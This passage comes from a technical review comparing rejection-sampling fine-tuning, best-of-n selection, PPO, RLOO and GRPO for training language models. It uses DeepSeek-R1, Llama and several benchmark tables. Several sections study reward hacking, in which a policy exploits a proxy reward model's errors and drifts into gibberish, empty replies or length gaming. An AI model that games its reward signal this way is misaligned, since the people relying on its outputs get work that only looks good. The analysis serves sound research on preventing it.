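On the Helpful and Harmless dataset, plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning did not improve the AlpacaEval result and lowered the MT-Bench score, while PPO improved both. On the WebGPT prompts, rejection sampling did slightly better than PPO, but its 1.2-point lead on AlpacaEval is well within the noise, since each win rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Khaki and colleagues suggest that plain rejection sampling did poorly because it ignores 15 of the 16 answers and can overfit. They ran only one round of it, whereas Meta ran several. Their PPO runs were also at a disadvantage, because limited memory forced them to use LoRA and 8-bit weights.

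Most of RS-DPO's gain seems to come from learning from bad answers as well as good ones. Pairing the best answer with the worst came within two points of RS-DPO on AlpacaEval. The threshold $\eta$ also has to be chosen carefully, since lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 raised the AlpacaEval win rate on Helpful and Harmless to 79.7% but cut it on WebGPT to 67.6%, below both PPO and plain rejection sampling.

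### DeepSeek-R1

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 placed rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. They first trained a separate model, R1-Zero, using GRPO and a verifier, with no demonstrations at all. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The recipe for R1 itself then had four stages:

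1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of a few thousand problems. The developers kept those that were correct and readable, had another model rewrite them in a conversational style, and fine-tuned on the result.
2. They trained this model with GRPO, mainly on problems with checkable answers.
3. They sampled from the new model, kept its correct answers and fine-tuned on these together with other data.
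4. They ran a second stage of reinforcement learning, which added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The first stage uses rejection sampling to provide starting data, and the third uses it on a much larger scale. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rejection sampling produced about 600,000 reasoning examples in the third stage, and another 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. The full set averages 5,355 tokens per example, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. A simple verifier could not grade some of the problems, so another model compared those answers with a reference. The developers discarded even correct answers if the reasoning contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. During reinforcement learning, they had used the reward to discourage mixed languages, which slightly lowered the model's performance.

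*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the paper, gives the scores after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing, and Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, measures a win rate against a baseline model.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 (RL) | After stage 3 (selected data) | After stage 4 (RL) |
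|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training on the small starting set made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points. The first stage of reinforcement learning recovered most of that loss. The third stage then raised AIME by 4 points and Aider-Polyglot by 19. Guo and colleagues credit the Aider-Polyglot gain to the added software-engineering data, which did not come from rejection sampling. Some scores fell in this stage, including one on a Chinese knowledge test that dropped from 91.9 to 86.4 and later recovered. The final stage of reinforcement learning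 improved preference test scores the most, adding 25 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 17 on Arena-Hard.

These scores track each step of one run, but they can't show the effect of skipping a step because the developers did not train a version of R1 that went straight from the first stage of reinforcement learning to the second. Guo and colleagues nevertheless consider both reinforcement learning and supervised training indispensable. They think a model discovers long chains of reasoning only through reinforcement learning, while supervised data is needed for tasks such as creative writing, which have no reliable reward. They therefore used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, since the model might learn to exploit the reward model if trained against it for longer.

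Rejection sampling may also suit tasks that take a long time to grade. DeepSeek's developers did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because slow tests held up the training loop. They list rejection sampling as one possible remedy, since the tests can then run before training starts.

### Passing skills to smaller models

Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 used selected answers to train smaller models. DeepSeek's developers compared this with training a small model directly with reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, and trained another for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science.

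| Test | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning did better on every test and took far less computation, not counting the computation used to train R1, the 671-billion-parameter model that produced the examples. Because R1 was much stronger than the small models, the comparison provides little evidence about rejection sampling from a model's own answers. The developers did not add reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning, but expected it to improve the small models substantially.

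Meta found that the versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved significantly on code when trained on answers from a larger, stronger model. The largest version, with 405 billion, gained nothing from training on its own answers and sometimes got worse. The team then checked its solutions with software tools and automatically written tests, let the model revise the ones that failed, and kept only the conversations that passed. About 20% of solutions failed at first and passed after revision. This produced around a million examples, and the team reports that repeated rounds of this training improved the model. Unchecked answers mostly repeat what the model already does, so tests can help by adding information it lacks.

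### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Developers of open models now commonly alternate between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lambert writes that the training of Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models of 2025 mirrors the R1 recipe. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes frontier pipelines as a loop in which each stage produces material for the next. For small budgets, it recommends a single pass of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, arguing that little is lost.

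Some recipes still use rejection sampling between stages of reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, a model for robots and other physical agents, follows the R1 pattern closely. According to *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a first stage of reinforcement learning improves the model's reasoning, but extending that reasoning to many more questions this way takes a lot of compute. The developers therefore have the trained model write four answers to each question in a large pool, then filter them for correctness and quality, which leaves about a million examples. They fine-tune a clean copy of the pretrained model on these examples and start the second stage of reinforcement learning from the result. The weights from the first stage are discarded, so the new model learns from that stage only through the selected answers.

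Other recipes use rejection sampling only to prepare the starting data, and draw the answers from a stronger teacher model. *WEFT* (2026) builds such data for agents that carry out sequences of tasks with software tools. A verifier checks each task separately. If the teacher fails one, *WEFT* restores the state from before that task and retries it instead of discarding the whole sequence.

The saving grows quickly with the number of tasks. If the teacher passes each task 80% of the time and retries are unlimited, a sequence of five tasks takes 6 attempts on average with this method, compared with 10 when every failure means starting over. For 20 tasks, the averages are 25 and 429.

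*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) applies best-of-n selection to systems that predict which item a user will choose next. A teacher writes several lines of reasoning for each user. A scoring model then measures how much each one raises the log-probability of the item that the user actually chose:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{item} \mid \text{history, reasoning}) - \log p(\text{item} \mid \text{history}).$$

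The developers keep the reasoning with the highest $\Delta$, but only if that $\Delta$ is positive. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, this rule can reject every candidate, so plausible reasoning that doesn't help the prediction never enters the training data.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recipe that combines skills without relying on stored answers. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models by fine-tuning followed by GRPO. It then used *on-policy distillation* in place of the mixed reinforcement learning stage in its previous recipe. The student model writes the answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. It therefore trains on its own current answers, as in PPO, and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token, which fine-tuning on a teacher's finished answers does not provide.

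### Leaving out a stage

In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a combination of the two. They trained two Qwen models to write code that answers questions about weather data, such as what the lowest surface temperature in Antarctica is. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, each model wrote eight answers per question, and the researchers kept at most two that earned full marks. Reinforcement learning used a method related to GRPO for up to 44 steps, starting from either the original model or the fine-tuned one. The table gives the average score on 125 new questions, where 1 is perfect.

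| Training | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.648 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 0.498 | 0.675 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.572 | 0.687 |
| Both in sequence | 0.521 | 0.708 |

Reinforcement learning alone beat fine-tuning alone at both model sizes. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning improved both models, but only the larger one did better with this combination than with reinforcement learning alone. Only 32% of the smaller model's sampled answers earned full marks, compared with 55% of the larger model's, so its fine-tuning data may have contained a larger share of easy questions. Yu and colleagues conclude only that the benefit depends on the size of the model and the type of question.

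The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Each score averages 500 answers, four per question, which gives a standard error of about 0.02 or more. The combination's lead of 0.021 for the larger model could be due to chance, and its deficit of 0.051 for the smaller one is only somewhat more convincing. The researchers trained each version once and chose the best checkpoints using the same 125 questions they used for scoring. When the larger model was fine-tuned first, it scored higher on numerical questions and locations but slightly lower on timing and unusual weather.

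## Does rejection sampling exploit the reward model's errors less than PPO?

At the sample sizes developers normally use, best-of-n exploits the reward model less than a long PPO run does, mainly because it optimises less. In a controlled comparison from 2022, the two methods looked similar at the same reward-model score, and PPO's best result was better. Best-of-n also starts to choose worse answers once n is large enough, and how large depends on the reward model's accuracy.

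### A reward model in place of people

Tracking true quality with human judges throughout an experiment would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a substitute. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Using these labels, they trained smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and measured the gold score.

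With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. A larger proxy has a smaller $b$, so its gold score falls later. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite.

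If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b = 2$, where the KL divergence is 4 nats and n is about 147.

| n | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Gold reward changes little near the best n, so a developer who misjudges that n by a factor of two loses almost nothing. Best-of-16 gets 90% of the maximum gold reward with about a ninth as many answers as the best n requires. Drawing 60,000 answers gives roughly the same gold reward as drawing four.

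Results on individual prompts are much more erratic than these averages. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 chose "A sponge". Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. Most people would surely prefer the sponge, so the gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for human judgement.

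### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall, which agrees with the calculation for RAFT's noise test. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors have to get worse as the answers become more unusual. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

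### The choice of yardstick

PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward. We can illustrate this by comparing the best-of-n curve above with a PPO curve that has the invented constants $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.18$.

| KL (nats) | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | below zero | 1.07 |

Comparing best-of-n and PPO at equal KL isn't fair, because a nat of KL doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. The comparison makes best-of-n look more efficient at 4 nats and PPO look safer at 16 nats, where best-of-n has lost its entire gain while PPO is still improving.

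KL counts every change in the policy, including changes that affect neither score. If PPO training raises the share of answers that begin with "Certainly" from 5% to 100%, that change alone adds $\log 20$, or 3.0 nats, which is almost as much as the total KL of best-of-64. Best-of-n changes probabilities only according to the reward model's score, so it doesn't pick up unrelated habits this way. Each PPO update also builds on the last one. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas best-of-n's grows only with the logarithm of n. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

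The proxy score is a better basis for comparison because both methods try to raise it. The gold-score curves for PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when plotted against proxy score. PPO at first needs a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it peaks at a higher gold score than best-of-n.

Best-of-n is therefore safer mostly because heavy optimization with it takes so much computation. Going from 64 answers to 60,000 takes over 900 times as much computation for every prompt, so nobody does it by accident. A PPO run can pass its peak gold reward if it isn't stopped in time. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has less of this protection, because the effects of selection compound over repeated rounds. RAFT's gold reward also fell after its peak, and RRHF drifted into friendly, empty replies when it sampled during training.

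In these experiments, a KL penalty did not reduce PPO's exploitation of the proxy. The gold score at a given KL was the same with and without the penalty, so the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they mostly used PPO's defaults.

Gao and colleagues also kept each proxy reward model fixed, whereas developers can collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model, as Meta did for Llama 2. Splitting a PPO run into $k$ rounds, with retraining between them, would add $b\,d \log k$ to the gold reward if the constants stay the same and the distances $d$ add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues derived this gain from their formula and did not test it. With the invented constants, retraining once halfway to 35 nats would raise the final reward from 1.07 to 1.80.

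Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, using GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the PPO formula fitted them well. With weak KL constraints, most runs performed best after only a quarter of the data. Teams that use DPO after rejection sampling therefore also need to watch for overoptimisation.

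### How many answers do the comparisons justify?

A better reward model moves the peak to a larger n, and one way to improve it is to train it on more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September, ask how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true rewards, which they assume to be normally distributed. The gain in average true reward is then at most about

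$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. It is a rough measure of how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another.

The part with $K$ is the most reward any policy can reach for a given drift. The part with $M$ comes from the limits of the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Even perfect use of the data could only pick the best of those, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Beyond that point, a larger KL budget can't help, and the curves from Gao and colleagues show that it can do harm.

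Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like $\log(pM)$. For best-of-n, KL is close to $\log n - 1$, so n should grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The theory is much less helpful for choosing n. With 100,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 1%, the recommended budget is 6.9 nats, or n of about 2,700. But the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee uses $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(pM)$, which gives 1.5 nats, or n of about 11. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset either. Developers still have to find the best n by testing several values against human judgements or a separate reward model.

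To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation across dataset sizes, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies.

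Returns to more data therefore diminish very quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with direct reweighting, which weights each of the 8,192 answers by the exponential of its proxy score. This approximates the policy PPO aims for, so the amount of feedback seems to limit best-of-n and PPO in the same way. However, they did not use human preferences or train a policy, and a real PPO run may reach unusual answers missing from 8,192 samples of the original model.

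### Is best-of-n a good choice when the reward model is flawed?

A reward model can be accurate on average and still cause best-of-n to pick bad answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is gibberish with a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it the maximum score of 1 and scores every other answer correctly, at close to 0.5. Its average squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-16 returns gibberish 0.16% of the time, best-of-1,000 returns it 9.5% of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

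Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this risk into a general bound. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the policy's own answers. They compare best-of-n with some better policy $\pi^*$, and measure how hard it is to find that policy's answers by the *coverage* $C$, the average of $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers from $\pi^*$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and n is large enough relative to $C$, best-of-n's shortfall in true reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

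$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

As in the win-rate bound from Sriraman and Block, a larger n shrinks the first term but gives the reward model's errors more weight in the second. Even with the ideal n, the shortfall can be as large as about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method has a shortfall of about $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

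Huang and colleagues also point out that the ideal policy under PPO's objective can fail to reach the better rate, whatever the KL coefficient. This policy weights responses exponentially by reward, with no cap, whereas best-of-n can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of n. In the gibberish example with $\beta = 0.05$, PPO's ideal policy would produce gibberish 69% of the time. Its KL divergence would be 5.7 nats, about the same as that of best-of-820, which returns gibberish only 8% of the time.

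Best-of-n has this theoretical advantage only when an extreme error is concentrated in very few answers. The similar curves in the experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that the errors of actual reward models are usually more spread out. PPO also has to sample the gibberish before it can learn to produce it. A run of 100,000 samples would include it about ten times even if the policy never changed, and each occurrence would make the next more likely.

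As an alternative, Huang and colleagues propose *inference-time pessimism*, which replaces the exponential weight with a linear one:

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

The algorithm draws n answers and chooses $\lambda$ so that their weights average 1. It then uses genuine rejection sampling to return an answer with probability proportional to its weight. The four answers about the sky, A to D, scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and the weights are 3 for A, 1 for C and 0 for the others. The algorithm returns A 75% of the time and C 25%. With exponential weights and the same $\beta$, A would be 7.4 times as likely as C.

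For a fixed $\beta$, the guaranteed quality doesn't fall as n grows. Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-8,192 on school mathematics problems, using Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from a single answer, with margins of error near one point.

| Reward model's parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
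| 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The regularised method clearly helped only with the weakest reward model. The comparison also favoured it, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ but fixed n at 8,192, far above what most developers would use. According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-n with a well-chosen n was mostly either more accurate than the regularised method in these experiments or needed fewer samples.

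Best-of-n also does better in theory if the aim is win rate rather than average reward. Sriraman and Block found that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate. The examples in which Huang and colleagues prove best-of-n suboptimal depend on a few rare answers with very high true rewards. Missing those answers greatly lowers the average reward but hardly changes the win rate. Sriraman and Block also construct cases where inference-time pessimism has a much lower win rate than their own method.

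According to both papers, best-of-n fails when n is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block draw many answers and return a random one from the top $1/m$, with $m$ fixed in advance. With $m = 16$ and 1,024 answers, the algorithm picks at random from the top 64. In the gibberish example, it would return gibberish at most 0.16% of the time, however many answers it drew. By the reward model's scores, its answer beats a single sampled answer about 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16. But the algorithm needs many more samples and still requires a good choice of $m$, so Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more popular.

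### Tests of gentler selection rules

*Soft best-of-n* draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scores. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues recommend it in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) as a hedge against the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer is the one whose score is most likely to be too high.

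They also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which generates a random number of answers, one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If scores follow a uniform distribution, the result is almost identical to PPO's target policy, with a KL difference below 0.007 nats at the same average score. Under that condition, PPO's target and best-of-n differ very little in how they exploit the reward model's errors. The gibberish example doesn't meet the condition because a few answers score far above the rest.

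If true quality rises with the reward model's score up to some point and falls after it, true reward under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. A simple search could then find the best n, given a sample of answers with known true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that true reward behaves this way in general, but it doesn't when good answers cluster around the median score and again near the 99th percentile. In that case, true reward falls and then rises again as n increases.

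Another approach is to lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so the algorithm subtracts a penalty from its score. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at the best n and at n = 512. They trained the small network only on answers to school mathematics problems.

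| Selection by | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school mathematics. On the other two tests, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model. This reward model was evidently a poor guide to those problems, and a milder selection rule could only reduce the harm from using it.

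Soft best-of-n has had less success with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026) tested it with 75 candidate actions on models that turn images and instructions into movements. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit "modest".

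The broadest test of regularised best-of-n on chat prompts found similarly small gains. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) drew 128 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They chose among the answers with five proxy reward models and judged the results with a sixth. They compared each selection rule head-to-head with plain best-of-128, so a 50% win rate means no difference.

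A rule that favours answers similar in meaning to the other candidates usually won 49% to 53% of comparisons. It reached 62% on harmlessness prompts with the weakest proxy, whose ranking of answers correlated only 0.09 with the judge's. With that proxy, even a randomly chosen answer beat best-of-128 slightly more than half the time.

Penalising answers to which the language model assigns low probability often made results worse, with win rates as low as 14%. Long answers have low total probabilities, so this penalty favours short ones. The best penalty strength was always the smallest that Ichihara and colleagues tried, which suggests that no penalty would have been better still. A much simpler rule, which favours longer answers by subtracting a constant divided by the answer's length, matched or beat plain best-of-128 in almost every test. However, the judge was a reward model, which may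 itself favour longer answers. With the most accurate of the five proxies, neither the length rule nor the similarity rule won more than 52% of comparisons.

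## Does rejection sampling keep up with newer policy-gradient methods?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning comes close to newer policy-gradient methods when it draws fresh answers often, but can fall well behind when it trains on one fixed set. In a 2025 comparison on mathematics, an improved version of RAFT scored within a point of GRPO. In a 2026 experiment that drew the fine-tuning answers only once, GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher. In a 2024 comparison on chat and summaries, RLOO, which learns from every answer it samples, beat RAFT, though sometimes narrowly.

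### Learning from every answer

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that language models rarely have the unstable updates that PPO guards against. PPO's developers designed it for policies that start out random, where one noisy update can do lasting damage. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each position, so its updates are much less erratic.

One set of experiments tested PPO with parts of it removed. Generalized advantage estimation has a setting, λ, that controls how far PPO relies on the value model's predictions instead of the reward that followed. Relying on the predictions reduces noise but brings in the value model's errors. Training reward was highest when PPO used only the actual reward, and it fell steadily as PPO relied more on the predictions. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and training went at least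 as well without it.

RLOO drops PPO's value model and clipping. It treats the whole answer as a single action and uses the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same prompt as the baseline.

The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. REINFORCE here subtracts a running average of past rewards.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
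|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE | 1 | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| DPO | none | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

RLOO beat RAFT on all three tests when both sampled the same number of answers per prompt, by an average of 5.3 points with two answers and 2.4 with four. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO on all three tests, but it beat DPO only on summaries and trailed four-answer RAFT on all three. The smaller differences may be noise, since RLOO scored four points lower on one dialogue test with four answers than with two.

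RAFT uses each batch less efficiently because it computes a gradient from only one of the n answers. RLOO averages n gradient terms, which makes each update less noisy. It also uses the size of the scores. If answer A about the sky had scored 0.51 instead of 0.7, barely ahead of C at 0.5, RAFT would still train on A alone, while RLOO would give A and C similar advantages of 0.18 and 0.16. RLOO with two answers per prompt roughly matched or beat RAFT with four in training reward.

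Ahmadian and colleagues did not test whether one method exploits the reward model more than the other. They also used no human judges, so RLOO's advantage on human preferences is less certain than it appears from the table.

### GRPO's advantage

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, takes the baseline from the whole group of answers. An answer with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

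The numerator of GRPO's advantage is RLOO's advantage multiplied by $(n-1)/n$, so the two differ mainly in GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Because of this division, doubling every score leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Like RAFT, GRPO is therefore insensitive to the scale of the reward, at least when there is no KL penalty.

For the original four answers about the sky, the weights are:

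| Answer | Score | RAFT | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | +0.37 | +1.43 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.65 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.39 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | −0.30 | −1.17 |

With a verifier, the weights depend on how often the policy solves the prompt. If the success rate is $p$ and the group is large, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The advantages are then

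$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

When the success rate on a prompt is 0.9, GRPO gives a correct answer an advantage of 0.33 and a wrong one −3. At a success rate of 0.1, a correct answer gets 3 and a wrong one gets −0.33. GRPO thus responds most strongly to successes or failures that are rare for that prompt.

The table shows how strongly each method pushes up a prompt's success rate, as a multiple of the plain policy gradient $\nabla p$, assuming many samples.

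| Method | Success rate 0.9 | Success rate 0.5 | Success rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, or fine-tuning on every correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Fine-tuning on one correct answer per prompt | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10 |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these weightings to the plain average of success rates. They compare the choice to picking between two standard losses for classifiers, where the better one depends on the task.

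GRPO also discards a prompt when its sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. With four answers per prompt, this happens to 66% of groups when the success rate is either 0.9 or 0.1.

### RAFT and GRPO on mathematics

Xiong and colleagues trained two models on prompts from a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current policy generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a verifier checked them. RAFT trained only on the correct answers.

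They also tested a variant called RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT's loss. These additions matter because each batch is used for more than one update. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
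| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | not tested |

Plain RAFT was about level with PPO on the Qwen model and one point behind on Llama. GRPO beat plain RAFT by 4.0 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama, but it led RAFT++ by only 0.2 and 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the gap between GRPO and plain RAFT therefore came from how RAFT reused its samples, and little came from leaving wrong answers out of training.

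The probability ratio helped only when combined with clipping, and without clipping the variant did worse than plain RAFT. Xiong and colleagues suggest that clipping is rare but prevents very large updates when it occurs, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues had found it unnecessary. Both can be right, because how useful clipping is depends on how far the policy moves before it samples again.

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed down and fell behind. Over the same period its *entropy*, a measure of how varied the model's token choices are, dropped much faster than GRPO's. When entropy is very low, a model reasons nearly the same way each time and rarely finds new solutions to the problems it still fails.

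Easy prompts probably contribute to this loss of variety. If all four answers to a prompt are correct, GRPO gets no training signal from them, while RAFT makes all four more probable and the correct answers it happened not to sample less probable. Over many rounds, this random reinforcement narrows the distribution even though accuracy on that prompt cannot improve.

Raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% slowed the loss of entropy and improved RAFT++ late in training. The limit mainly restrains unlikely tokens. Under the usual 20% limit, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012, while a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20% even without the limit because it would exceed 1.

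### What does filtering prompts contribute?

Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE mainly to the fact that GRPO doesn't train on prompts for which every sampled answer is wrong. Their version of REINFORCE gives correct answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline. When every answer to a prompt is wrong, the REINFORCE update makes all of them less likely without giving the model a correct answer to learn from.

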